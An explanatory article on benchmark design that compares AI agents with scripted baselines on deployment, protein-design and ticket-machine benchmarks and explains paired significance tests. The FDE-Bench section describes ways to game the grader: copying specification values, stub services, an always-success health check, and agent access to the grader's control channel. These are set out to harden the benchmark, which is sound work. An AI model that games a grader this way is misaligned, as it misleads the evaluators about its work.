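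The grader then deletes everything the agent was running, copies its configuration files into a clean environment and starts the service again. An agent therefore gets no credit for a program that it started by hand. The grader checks four layers:

- **Build (b):** the containers build correctly.
- **Readiness (r):** the service starts and stays up.
- **Behaviour (e):** it gives the right responses.
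- **Conformance (c):** it obeys the other rules, such as a ban on passwords in plain text.

Each letter is 1 if every check in that layer passes and 0 otherwise:

score = 0.25 × (b + b×r + b×r×e + b×r×c)

A service that builds and starts but fails the last two layers scores 0.5. One that doesn't build scores 0, however good the rest of the configuration is. A task counts as solved only if the score is 1. In an early pilot, the developers gave credit for the share of checks passed in the last two layers. Under that rule, a single failed check produced five different scores across seven tasks, because some tasks had more checks than others.

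### The release gate

Before release, every task had to pass a gate. The reference solution had to solve it, and three trivial submissions had to fail:

1. The do-nothing submission returns the files unchanged.
2. The specification copy turns the text of the specification into configuration files without opening the application's code.
3. The generic stub is a minimal program that answers at the right network address but does none of the application's work.

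If a trivial submission crashes because of an error in the test system, the gate does not count the crash as the required failure. The developers also wrote a second solution to each task using a different method, which guards against a grader that accepts only its author's approach. They have records of the second solution passing on 132 of the 136 tasks.

The reference solution also helped the developers maintain the benchmark. They left three tasks out of the first results. On one, the reference solution had stopped working because a packaging mistake had removed a setting its server needed. On the other two, the grader crashed. The developers restored all three tasks after repairs, and six of the seven models solved the one with the packaging mistake.

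### When copying the specification was enough

The gate includes the specification copy because of a failure in the pilot. The developers compared the early specifications with the hidden checks and found that 58 of the 61 fixed values in the checks appeared word for word in the specifications. A program that only copied these values into configuration files solved the pilot tasks outright, so Ding and colleagues discarded the pilot results.

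They then rewrote every file that agents could see, keeping only what a customer could observe from outside. Each specification now lists the only numbers that may appear in both it and the hidden checks. The checks also generate their requests at grading time, so a program with prepared replies won't pass. The specification copy and the generic stub became a permanent part of the gate.

A specification can also contain too little. The first full version graded 63 requirements, across 57 tasks, that no specification mentioned. In 29 of these cases, the service had to stay healthy for a fixed period that the agent was not told about. A revision closed 56 of the gaps, mostly by stating the requirement or by making a check less strict about how the agent had arranged its services. Seven remain, on four tasks. The gate could not have found any of the 63, because the trivial submissions fail whether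 or not the instructions are complete, and someone writing a reference solution can know what the grader checks without reading the specification.

### What the floors, models and engineer scored

Seven models each attempted every task once, with the same simple scaffold. The union is the share of tasks that at least one model solved.

| Submission | Solved | Average score | New builds | Repairs |
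|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Union of the seven models | 92.6% | | | |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 0.857 | 0.777 | 0.932 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8% | 0.855 | 0.761 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.9% | 0.842 | 0.780 | 0.900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.9% | 0.831 | 0.723 | 0.932 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.2% | 0.811 | 0.682 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2% | 0.785 | 0.720 | 0.846 |
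| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.9% | 0.719 | 0.576 | 0.854 |
| Generic stub | 0% | 0.438 | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Specification copy | 0% | 0.335 | 0.269 | 0.396 |
| Template (109 tasks) | 0% | 0.275 | 0.236 | 0.311 |
| Do-nothing submission | 0% | 0.217 | 0.004 | 0.418 |

The template is a fourth floor, but it was not part of the gate. It is a fixed program that writes standard configuration files like those an engineer might start from.

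The two best models are too close to separate statistically, but Gemini 3.6 Flash is clearly ahead of Flash-Lite. The most common failure, in 110 of the 313 unsolved attempts, was a service that built but did not start and stay up. Ten tasks were not solved by any of the seven models. The reference solution solves all ten, so they are possible, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, solved four of them in a separate trial on earlier versions of the tasks.

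The developers also recruited one junior forward-deployed engineer, who had not helped build the benchmark, to attempt 25 of the tasks while directing Claude Sonnet 5. The engineer solved 23 (92%), while the same model working alone solved 18 (72%). With the floor at 0%, Sonnet's normalised score on these tasks is 0.78 if the ceiling is the engineer's score and 0.72 if it is the reference solution's.

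The five extra tasks may not all be due to the engineer. The engineer worked through Claude Code, a more capable scaffold than the one the models had, and nobody recorded how long the work took. Running Sonnet alone in Claude Code would have shown how much of the difference came from the scaffold. With one engineer and 25 tasks, the difference could also be due to chance. But the engineer solved one task that none of the seven models had solved.

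### Partial credit for unchanged files

The do-nothing submission averages 0.418 on repairs and 0.004 on new builds. A new build starts with no working configuration, so unchanged files nearly always fail at the first layer. For repair tasks, the developers put a fault into a complete configuration, much of which may still work. The unchanged files score 0.75 on 20 of the 136 tasks.

The average scores of the models on the two kinds of task are therefore not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.846 on repairs and 0.720 on new builds, which looks like a clear advantage on repairs. Measured from the do-nothing score, the advantage almost disappears:

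repairs: (0.846 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418) = 0.74

new builds: (0.720 − 0.004) / (1 − 0.004) = 0.72

Luna did solve more of the repairs completely, 74.3% compared with 51.5% of the new builds, and the do-nothing submission solves none of either. The two results are consistent because Luna's failed attempts improved on the starting files by different amounts. Its failed repairs averaged about 0.40, roughly what unchanged files earn on a typical repair task, while its failed new builds averaged about 0.42 after starting from almost nothing. The share of tasks solved shows how often the model finishes the job. The average score is informative about unfinished work only if readers know how much credit the starting files already earned.

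All seven models solved a larger share of the repair tasks than of the building tasks, by an average of 30.7 percentage points. The two groups contain different applications and requirements, so this gap doesn't prove that repairing is easier than building.

### Why a crude stub beats a template

The generic stub averages 0.438 and the template 0.275, although the template makes some attempt to deploy the real application. The template has results for only 109 tasks, but even if it had scored 1 on all 27 missing tasks, its average over the full set would have been 0.42, still below the stub's.

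The scoring formula probably explains the result. The stub has no dependencies, so little can go wrong when it builds and starts, and it scored exactly 0.5 on 100 of the 136 tasks. The template has to handle the application's real requirements, and one missing component can stop the build and reduce the score to 0. An engineer would probably rather correct the template's files than start from the stub, but the score depends on how many stages the service passes, so a nearly correct configuration that doesn't build gets no credit.

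The order varies with the kind of task, which is another reason to run several floors. On tasks about running services under an orchestrator such as Kubernetes, the template averaged 0.540 and the stub 0.469, though the template may again have covered fewer tasks.

The stub's score also helps to interpret the models' partial credit. The seven models' average scores on unsolved attempts ranged from 0.40 to 0.48, about the same as the stub's 0.438. The comparison is rough because models mostly fail on harder tasks, where the stub might score less. Still, a program that ignores the application can score about 0.45, so a model with that score on a failed task hasn't necessarily done nearly half of the work.

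### What the gate cannot show

The three trivial submissions must score 0% because the gate removes any task that one of them solves. Their score shows that the selection worked but doesn't measure how hard deployment is. The template, however, took no part in the selection, so its failure on all 109 tasks is evidence that standard configuration files are not enough.

The gate also does not measure how hard a task is for a good model. The developers wanted the best agent to solve 35% to 60% of the tasks, but Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 75%. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 5 solved 11 of the first 12 tasks it attempted.

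The twelfth task shows the limits of a reference solution. The task's instructions did not mention that the grader would fetch the finished container from a registry, where containers are stored. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both failed at that stage. The reference solution, three of the seven models and the engineer solved the task, so it was possible, but the instructions may be partly to blame for the two Claude models' failures. Ding and colleagues kept the task in the results and showed that removing it would change each model's solved rate by less than one point.

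A gate also tests only the shortcuts its developers thought of, and an outsider might find others. The developers tried three further tricks aimed at the grader itself. None solved any of the 135 tasks they covered, though a health check that always reports success got past the readiness layer. In an early version, programs on the agent's side could reach the control channel of the grader's own containers. A separate security check found this flaw, which the trivial submissions would have missed because none of them tries to interfere with the grader.

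One run of the gate can't show that the grader gives the same verdict every time. Two of the gate's runs failed when the computer was short of memory but passed when repeated while it was idle. Repeated runs of the reference solution on 30 tasks gave matching results, but the developers haven't repeated the test on the whole benchmark.

None of FDE-Bench's floors is a serious attempt at the job. An experienced engineer could write a script that, without a language model, reads the application's code, identifies its dependencies and chooses a configuration to suit them. The zeros in the table don't show how many of the 136 tasks such a script would solve.

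## 2026: agents compared with scripts that do the whole job

Unlike FDE-Bench's floors, the scripts in two other 2026 benchmarks attempt the whole job, which is designing proteins in one benchmark and selling metro tickets in the other. In a tournament from late 2025, simple programs written by people competed against programs written by language models.

### BioDesignBench: a pipeline that designs proteins

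A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Someone who wants a new protein, for instance one that attaches to a virus, can do much of the work on a computer. A typical procedure has three steps:

1. A generative model such as RFdiffusion proposes a backbone, which is the shape of the chain without its particular amino acids.
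2. A second model, such as ProteinMPNN, chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape.
3. A structure predictor estimates how the chain would really fold, and the designer discards the candidates that look wrong.

The generative tools are partly random, so the same request gives a different candidate each time and designers repeat the steps many times. Designers also have to decide which part of the virus to target, how strictly to filter the candidates and when to stop. A script fixes these choices in advance, while an agent can make them case by case.

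BioDesignBench, which Kim and Romero published in May 2026, tests whether agents do this well. Its 76 tasks come from scientific papers dated 2024 to 2026. In 47 tasks the agent designs a protein from scratch, and in 29 it changes an existing one. The mix is uneven, with 25 scaffolds (frames that hold other parts in place), 19 binders, 12 enzymes, 11 fluorescent proteins and nine antibodies. Agents have 17 tools and can earn up to 100 points on each task:

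| Component | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 20 | Choosing suitable kinds of tools |
| Orchestration | 15 | Using them in a sensible order, checking results and adapting |
| Quality | 35 | A structure predictor's confidence in the designs |
| Feasibility | 15 | Valid amino acids, suitable length and composition |
| Diversity | 10 | The number of designs and how much they differ |
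| Novelty | 5 | Difference from the known protein |

Fixed calculations decide 72 of the points, and a panel of three language models decides the other 28.

Romero Lab calls its script a "deterministic hardcoded pipeline", but its leaderboard does not list the steps. "Deterministic" presumably describes the order of the calls, since the generative tools give varying results unless someone fixes their random seeds. Thirty-five of the 100 points are for how the work is done, including adapting to results along the way, so a fixed sequence may lose points even when its proteins are good. The other 65 points are for the designs themselves and would be more useful to a laboratory that only wants good proteins.

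### DeepSeek between the pipeline and the human scores

The table shows each model's result when it worked without guidance. The last two columns give the normalised score, with the pipeline at 0 and either the human expert or the human oracle at 1.

| | Score | Expert at 1 | Oracle at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oracle | 74.8 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Human expert | 61.2 | 1 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.4 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
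| GPT-5 | 55.6 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Pipeline | 54.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | −1.86 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1 | −6.59 | −2.24 |

DeepSeek closed 89% of the gap between the pipeline and the expert, but only 30% of the gap between the pipeline and the oracle. The first percentage is sensitive to small changes in the scores because the expert scored only seven points more than the pipeline. Romero Lab's summary on the same leaderboard lists scores of 54.5 for the pipeline, 61.7 for the expert and 75.2 for the oracle, without explaining why they differ from those in the main table. By the summary's scores, DeepSeek closed 82% of the gap to the expert and 29% of the gap to the oracle.

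Kim and Romero conclude that the strongest agents beat the pipeline but "consistently underperform expert practice". Two of the four models did score higher than the pipeline. The claim that agents underperform is better supported by the comparison with the oracle than by the one with the expert, who led DeepSeek by only 0.8 points. The leaderboard gives no margins of error, so a lead that small could be due to chance.

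It also doesn't define either human row. "Human expert" most naturally means a specialist who attempted the tasks. The source code of Romero Lab's *BioDesignBench Leaderboard* contains a small clue about the oracle. It marks the expert with a picture of a scientist and the oracle with a sheet of paper, which is also its icon for the link to the research paper. Since the tasks come from publications, the oracle may be the published designs, scored like any other submission. If so, the oracle's 74.8 represents the outcome of whole research projects rather than one specialist's attempt at the tasks.

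Each model also attempted the tasks in a guided mode that bundled the tools into ready-made workflows. Guidance raised Claude's score from 41.2 to 50.2 and Gemini's from 8.1 to 8.8, but it lowered DeepSeek's by 1.9 points and GPT-5's by 0.3. Even with guidance, Claude scored four points below the pipeline. Knowing the usual order of the steps was evidently not enough, because an agent can still stop early or submit poor candidates.

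The leaderboard's "Zero-Score" column can't be treated as a failure rate, because it is unclear what it counts. Unguided Gemini has a 75 there, out of 76 tasks, and an average score of 8.1. If 75 tasks had scored zero, Gemini would have needed about 616 points on the remaining one, where the maximum is 100. The column may count tasks without a usable design, which could still earn a few points for the approach. The source code takes the number from a field called "tasks_with_zero", without a definition of what was zero.

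### Would more checking improve the designs?

Kim and Romero think the agents' main weakness is that they check their designs too little. The agents generated backbones about as often as the expert but used the tools that evaluate designs only about 14% as much. The leaderboard reports a correlation of 0.68, over 836 attempts, between the number of kinds of check per design and the total score. Since 836 is 11 times 76, the attempts appear to come from the eight agent runs and the three reference rows. If so, they include 152 attempts by Gemini, nearly all of them very poor. If Gemini also made few checks, those attempts alone could account for much of the correlation.

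To test the explanation more directly, Romero Lab reran 18 of the tasks, covering all nine combinations of protein family and design approach, under two new conditions. In one, the agent had to apply at least three kinds of check to every candidate. In the control, it used about the same amount of computing but only a narrow range of checks. Comparing the two should show whether any gain came from the variety of checks or from extra work.

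| | Unchanged | At least three kinds of check | Narrow range of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.7 | 68.1 (+9.3) | 56.4 (−2.3) |
| GPT-5 | 46.8 | 62.7 (+15.9) | 61.5 (+14.7) |
| Human expert | 56.7 | | 55.1 (−1.6) |

DeepSeek's results fit the explanation well, but GPT-5's do not, because GPT-5 gained almost as much in the control. Only 1.2 points of its gain can be attributed to the variety of checks. Romero Lab acknowledges that GPT-5 responded similarly to both conditions and bases its causal claim on DeepSeek, so the evidence for that claim comes from one model on 18 tasks.

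GPT-5 may have had a bad unchanged run. Its score of 46.8 on the 18 tasks was 8.8 points below its average on the full benchmark, while DeepSeek's score on the same tasks was only 1.7 points below its own average. After an unlucky first run, almost any new instruction would appear to help. A second unchanged run would have helped check this.

The scores for the separate components cast more doubt on the result:

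| | Approach | Orchestration | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, unchanged | 13.4 | 11.2 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek V3, three kinds of check | 18.4 | 12.3 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5, unchanged | 8.3 | 6.2 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5, three kinds of check | 18.3 | 11.7 | 15.0 |
| Human expert, unchanged | 18.3 | 9.3 | 11.1 |

The extra checks did not improve either model's designs, whose predicted quality stayed about the same. Approach and orchestration account for 6.1 points of DeepSeek's gain and 15.5 points of GPT-5's. Some of the improvement was almost guaranteed, because the approach score rewards agents for using suitable kinds of tools and the new instruction told them to use more kinds.

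On these 18 tasks, DeepSeek scored two points higher than the expert before any change. Both models' designs also scored higher on quality than the expert's, though the expert's strength was its approach. The quality score depends on a computer's confidence in a predicted structure, so it can't prove that the models' proteins would work better in a laboratory. The results do suggest that much of the expert's score came from following good practice. This experiment includes no result for the pipeline, so there is no minimum score to compare the improved agents against.

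### Newer models and laboratory tests

These four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and in September the leaderboard listed no newer ones. The best evidence on later models comes from Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, which produced and tested binders that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 had designed. It concluded that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks.

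Laboratory measurements are stronger evidence than a predictor's confidence, although Adaptyv worked on the project with Anthropic, which makes the models. The tasks did not come from BioDesignBench, so the results don't show by how much these models would outperform its pipeline. But they make DeepSeek's score of 60.4 a poor guide to what agents can now do in protein design.

### MetroLLM-Bench: where a fixed order of calls is enough

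The ticket-machine program that Hendriks tested has a much more predictable job. MetroLLM-Bench has 955 cases, 238 of them reserved for testing, from six metro systems with 37 to 414 stations. In one case, a passenger wants to cross San Francisco Bay while the tunnel is closed. The agent should find the closure in the disruption feed, plan a route to the last open station, work out the fare and direct the passenger to a free replacement bus. It should then submit a form that the machine can display.

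The script's overall score of 77.1 conceals large differences between categories. The middle column of this table shows the highest score among seven leading models for which Hendriks compares categories:

| Category | Best of seven models | Script | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 97.7 | 93.5 | 4.2 |
| Fares | 97.7 | 91.7 | 6.0 |
| Policy | 96.9 | 73.3 | 23.6 |
| Accessibility | 91.1 | 69.7 | 21.4 |
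| Time of service | 87.2 | 52.1 | 35.1 |

In the routing and fare cases, the script does little more than pass on answers from the planner and the calculator. The time cases depend on things such as opening hours and last trains, so the right answer may be to sell no ticket. There are only 22 time cases and 20 accessibility cases, but gaps of more than 20 points are too large to dismiss.

Every model that beat the script overall also beat it in each category for which Hendriks quotes that model's score. The smallest lead was 3.7 points, on routing, where one model scored 97.2 and the script 93.5. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest score of the seven models on the time cases, 68.6, but still beat the script by 16.5 points. Lower-ranked models may well trail the script in some categories. Gemma 4 26B, for example, scored 82.0 overall and could have scored below the script on routing, but the category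 comparison doesn't include it.

A small model, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen that Hendriks had trained for the job, beat the script on the overall score, averaging 79.7, which was 2.6 points higher. On the part of the score that needs no language model as a judge, such as correct routes and fares, it averaged 81.2 against the script's 84.6. Its three training runs scored 76.8, 82.1 and 84.7 on that part, so only one of them beat the script, by 0.1 points.

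### Models below the ticket-machine script

Three ranked models scored lower than the script overall: Mistral Nemo 12B (56.7), Qwen3.5-0.8B (60.0) and Qwen3.5-2B without the extra training (71.9). Hendriks left Gemma 4 E4B (66.8), Gemma 4 E2B (42.8) and Llama 3.1-8B (38.7) out of the ranking because they so often failed to submit a valid form.

Hendriks does not consider the excluded models' scores comparable with those of models that finish normally. That is reasonable in a study of how well models reason about metro journeys, but a metro operator would care if a ticket machine never finished the transaction, and a script's main attraction is that it can always submit something. With the excluded models counted, six of the 26 did worse than the script.

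The settings also affect a model's lead over the script. Under the settings that Hendriks used for most models, Qwen3.8-27B beat the script by 4.9 points on the score that needs no judge. With a higher output limit and its developer's recommended settings, the lead grew to 7.6 points. The first lead was smaller partly because the model sometimes reached the output limit before it finished reasoning. If researchers adjust the settings for each model, they should also make some adjustments to the script.

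### What the script could see, and what it ignored

The ticket-machine script had one advantage over the models. For checks on time and disruptions, it read structured fields in the case file, such as the time of a request or the status of a line, while the models received a written prompt and had to look up or work out what mattered.

This advantage doesn't explain the script's good results, since it didn't need those fields to give a route or a fare. It scored only 52.1 on the time cases, and might have scored less without the fields. A real ticket machine would probably receive the time and the closures as structured data too, so the fields are realistic. A fair comparison would give them to the models as well.

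The script also never called four of the six information tools: the disruption feed, the knowledge base, and the tools for looking up stations and lines. A simple rule could check the station's facilities whenever a passenger asks for step-free access, and another could search the knowledge base for the words in a policy question. Such rules would not handle every request, but they might close much of the 20-point gaps. A transit company's programmers could therefore probably write a script that scores higher than the 77.1 this short one achieved.

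Hendriks bases the argument for using a language model on maintenance as well as scores. When a fare rule changes, a conventional ticket machine needs new code, tests and a software release, whereas a model can read the new rule in plain language. The benchmark doesn't measure how much work either approach needs over several years. Both its script and the models also depend on a fare calculator that somebody else keeps up to date.

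### A tournament between programs

Both of these scripts were fairly simple, but scripts can be much better or worse, as *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis, 2025) shows. In this study, language models wrote programs in advance, and the programs then competed without any model, so both sides were ordinary software.

The programs ran delivery companies with two vehicles each, and met in matches of one against one:

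1. An auction house announces a parcel, with its weight, pick-up point and destination.
2. Each company names a price. The lower price wins, and the company receives that amount for the delivery.
3. After 50 parcels, each company plans its routes and delivers everything it has won.
4. The company with the higher profit wins the match.

Setting a good price is difficult because the cost of delivering a parcel depends on the other parcels. A van already driving from Bern to Zurich can carry a second parcel for almost nothing. Accepting a loss on an early parcel can therefore be worthwhile if later parcels fit the same route and recover the loss.

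GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 each wrote ten programs, two for each of five prompting methods. These competed against 12 programs by students at EPFL, a Swiss university, and five simple programs by members of its AI laboratory. The 57 programs played 38,304 matches on four simplified road maps.

The main result is that 33 of the 40 model-written programs had a lower win rate over the whole tournament than very simple programs did. The count is based on these overall win rates, not head-to-head results, and it depends on which simple program is used for comparison. The last column follows from the published win rates.

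| Simple program | How it sets its price | Matches won | Model-written programs below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Cost of driving this parcel alone, with one vehicle | 32.8% | 16 of 40 |
| Honest | Extra cost of adding the parcel to its current plan | 45.2% | 22 of 40 |
| Fixed bid | Average extra cost of ten made-up parcels, every time | 68.9% | 33 of 40 |
| Opponent model | Its own extra cost or its rival's, whichever is higher | 72.0% | 34 of 40 |
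| Risk-seeking | As above, but starting from an average and moving towards current costs | 73.6% | 35 of 40 |

The fixed-bid program bids the same price for every parcel, yet it easily beat the honest program, which bids roughly what a delivery costs and so makes almost no profit. The fixed-bid program makes money whenever a parcel happens to suit its route. A script's author needs to understand what the score rewards, because calculating more carefully doesn't help if the aim is wrong.

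### How the human programs got ahead

Students' programs took the first five places, and the top one won 97% of its matches. Danassis takes this to show that human-written code is clearly superior. But the comparison has biases in both directions.

The 12 student programs were selected for strength, so they do not represent a typical class. Eight had reached the last eight of a course tournament in 2020, and the researchers picked the other four because they did well against the five simple programs. Even so, four of the 12 ranked below the fixed-bid program. The model-written programs were not selected this way, but the researchers tested them and had the models repair every fault the researchers could find. A student's program that crashed, by contrast, lost the match, and one crashed about 15 times per tournament.

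The models also differed greatly. Six of GPT-5's ten attempts produced a program that beat the fixed bid, compared with one of 30 for the other three models combined. Luck played a large part too. From the same prompt, GPT-5 wrote one program that won 84% of its matches and another that won 53%.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 Pro the winning student's code and asked it to improve the code. The new version won 89.7 of 112 matches per tournament, compared with 108.2 for the original, and would have placed tenth. These models are more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models would do with the same code. The difference between the scripts is less likely to become outdated. Programs written by people for the same job won anywhere from 32% to 97% of their matches, so a claim that an agent is "better than a script" means very little unless it specifies the script.

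### Same information, tools and limits

A fair script gets the same information as the agent. If the script may read a field that gives the state of each line, the agent's instructions should include that field too. Neither should have access to the expected answer, and this needs checking because case files often store the answer next to the input.

The agent and the script should also have the same tools, calls and computing time. Equal computing time matters a great deal in protein design. If the agent may generate 200 candidates, the script should also generate 200 and keep those that score highest on a rule chosen in advance. If the script generated only 20, the comparison would mainly measure the benefit of more attempts.

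A script can branch, repeat a step and discard weak candidates in response to its results, as long as the code contains the rules for doing so. For example, a pipeline might generate designs until ten of them pass three separate checks or the time runs out. That would do much of what Kim and Romero found missing in agents.

Someone who knows the field can build a strong script by starting with the shortest version that finishes the job, running it on practice tasks, and sorting the failures by cause to see which rule to add next. In the metro benchmark, the first addition would probably deal with opening hours. The script should also have a safe answer for when a tool fails, such as a valid form stating that the service is unavailable. The author should limit the working time, perhaps to two days, and publish the limit, since a reader will judge an agent's lead differently if the script took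 an hour than if it took a month.

### Practice tasks and a frozen version

A programmer should write and tune the script using only practice tasks. Otherwise, they could add a special rule for each test task the script fails. MetroLLM-Bench has 717 cases outside its test set. Hendriks trained the small Qwen models on examples from these cases, and a programmer could use the same cases to improve the script. The comparison favours the model if it was trained on these cases but the script was not tuned on them.

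BioDesignBench makes this harder for outsiders. It publishes only three example tasks, for nine combinations of protein family and approach, and keeps the rest secret so that models can't train on them. Romero Lab also accepts only language models as submissions, optionally with different tools, so someone who thinks a better pipeline would beat DeepSeek has no direct way to enter it. A benchmark that publishes a script as its floor should let others submit a stronger one.

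The author should freeze the script before running the test and publish that exact version. The simple programs from EPFL meet this condition unusually well, because the laboratory wrote them before language models could program, so nobody can have adjusted them to beat one. Hendriks includes the ticket-machine script with the benchmark's code, where anyone can inspect it. If an author finds a serious fault after the test, they should run the corrected script on new test tasks, or at least report its results beside the original's.

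Authors can also make the script too weak, which is harder to notice than cheating. Researchers who present a new agent have little reason to spend a week improving the script it is compared with. Having independent authors write the script helps, as does scoring the product separately from the method. A protein pipeline shouldn't lose to an agent because a judge preferred the agent's method, unless the benchmark is meant to measure method.

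### Repeated runs

A script that follows the same steps every time can still get different results, because its tools may be random. At least three of EPFL's five programs also use random numbers themselves. Across the 12 tournaments the researchers ran, the fixed-bid program averaged 77.2 wins per tournament, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5.0. Those ranked just above and below it averaged 79.4 and 73.9, so a single tournament could easily have put the three in a different order.

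If two systems vary equally from run to run, with a standard deviation of s, and each has k runs, the uncertainty in the difference between their averages is

standard error = s × √(2 / k)

A difference of less than about twice the standard error of the difference could well be chance. If scores on BioDesignBench had a standard deviation of two points, a figure invented for this example, that standard error would be 2.8 points with one run each. DeepSeek's lead of 6.2 points over the pipeline would then be just large enough to trust, but GPT-5's lead of 1.4 points would be too small. Confirming a lead that small would take about 17 runs of each.

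Repeating runs reduces only the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the tools and models. To judge whether the same lead would appear on other tasks, evaluators need enough tasks that represent the work well. A script that gives identical results every time, like the one for the ticket machine, doesn't need a second run, so evaluators can put all their effort into testing more cases.

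## Reading results in which the script wins some tasks and loses on average

Take an invented benchmark of 100 tasks with pass-or-fail grading. An agent and a deterministic script, one that gives the same result every time, each attempt every task once:

| | Script passes | Script fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passes | 41 | 21 | 62 |
| Agent fails | 9 | 29 | 38 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

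The agent solves 62 tasks and the script solves 50, including nine that the agent fails. That nine can't be worked out from the totals, which would be the same if the number of tasks only the script solves were anything from 0 to 38. At 0, the script's only advantage would be its lower price, while at 38 the two would mostly solve different tasks. Benchmark authors should therefore publish the result for each task, or at least the four counts in the table.

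### Testing the 12-point lead

Only the tasks that exactly one of the two solves, called discordant tasks, show which is better. The other 70 tasks treat them alike. McNemar's exact test, which amounts to a sign test on pass-or-fail results, therefore uses only the 30 discordant tasks:

1. Assume that the agent and the script are equally good, so that each discordant task is equally likely to go to either.
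2. The number of script wins then behaves like the number of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin.
3. Add up the probabilities of 0 to 9 heads, then double the sum, because an equally large lead for the script would have been just as surprising.

If one system alone solves b tasks and the other alone solves c, the calculation is

p = 2 × (sum of C(b + c, k) for k from 0 to the smaller of b and c) / 2^(b + c)

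where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from n. For 21 and 9, p is about 0.043. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. By the usual 5% threshold the lead is significant, but only just. Had the agent failed one of the 21 tasks that only it solved, p would have been 0.061.

*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) uses this exact formula because a common approximation becomes unreliable below about 25 discordant tasks. A few discordant tasks can still be good evidence if the split is lopsided. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method alone solves eight of 20 problems and the other alone solves one. That split gives a p-value of 0.039, which is slightly stronger evidence than a split of 21 to 9.

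A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks would give a p of about 0.087 for the same 62 and 50. It would allow for the chance that one system got easier tasks, which can't happen when both systems attempt the same tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of published model scores and found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions to detect the same difference.

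Kotawala also asks how large a benchmark must be to detect a lead reliably. For an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05, the approximate answer is

tasks needed = 7.85 × (D − L²) / L²

where D is the share of discordant tasks and L is the true lead. With D = 0.30 and L = 0.12, the benchmark would need about 156 tasks. A team that built another 100-task benchmark of the same kind could easily miss a real lead of 12 points.

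### Graded scores

McNemar's test can't use partial credit. For graded scores, Kotawala recommends the paired bootstrap, in which the researcher repeatedly resamples the tasks and averages the agent's lead over the script on each sample. Agarwal and colleagues recommend similar intervals for Atari games, but they resample training runs instead of tasks. The lead is significant at the 5% level if the range of the middle 95% of the averages excludes zero. This range, which shows how much the lead depends on the choice of tasks, would be about 2 to 22 points on the 100 pass-or-fail tasks.

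The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and doesn't otherwise use their exact values. Suppose the agent's lead on six tasks is 40, 30, 20, 15, −10 and 5 points. The smallest difference gets rank 1 and the largest gets rank 6, so the script's only win, by 10 points, has rank 2. If each sign were decided by a coin toss, the script's ranks would add up to 2 or less in three of the 64 equally likely patterns. Doubling 3/64 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.094. A sign test, which uses only the count of five wins and one loss, gives 0.219.

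The bootstrap and the Wilcoxon test can even favour different systems. If a script beats an agent by one point on 90 tasks and loses by 50 points on the other ten, the agent's average lead is 4.1 points, which would be significant under the bootstrap. The Wilcoxon test would show a significant advantage for the script, because its 90 small wins have a larger rank sum than its ten large losses. The bootstrap is more relevant to someone who will be paid according to the total score, and the Wilcoxon test to someone who wants to know which system usually does better.

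With few tasks, one large difference can decide the average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a five-task comparison in which one set-up led by 0.054 overall and by 0.300 on a single task. If the 0.054 is a plain average, the leader was slightly behind on the other four tasks combined.

### Related tasks

These tests all assume that the tasks are independent. Suppose 12 of the 21 tasks that only the agent solved are versions of one refund request with different names and dates. If the agent can handle one version, it can probably handle them all, so the 12 wins are closer to a single piece of evidence. Counting them as one win makes the split 10 to 9, which is no evidence of a difference.

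Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects, was too small to reliably detect four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten. After allowing for differences between subjects, the number rose to six. One lead of 6.6 points seemed to need only 432 questions to detect, but it came largely from a few subjects, and the adjusted figure was 13,621.

The remedy is to resample whole families of related tasks in the bootstrap, or to average the differences within each family and run the Wilcoxon test on those averages. Pooling several agents' results creates the same problem. *SudoBench* (2026) points out that a test that pools the same scenarios across models counts each scenario once per model, so its p-value is too small.

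### The tests in two late-2026 papers

*Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests ABCAgent, which works partly like a script. A language model writes a program for a type of task, and the program then does the work, calling a model only for steps that are hard to code. The paper compares it with an ordinary agent that uses the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at every step.

On the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, each system made four attempts per task. ABCAgent succeeded all four times on 71.9% of the tasks and the ordinary agent on 47.4%. Each task is pass-or-fail on this measure, so Qi and colleagues used McNemar's exact test, which gave a p of 0.0001. The average success rate was 81.6% for ABCAgent and 60.8% for the ordinary agent. Here each task is scored from 0 to 4 successes, so they used the Wilcoxon test. ABCAgent had more successes on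 46 tasks, fewer on 16 and the same number on 52. The ordinary agent therefore did better on about a quarter of the tasks where the two differed, although its average was 21 points lower.

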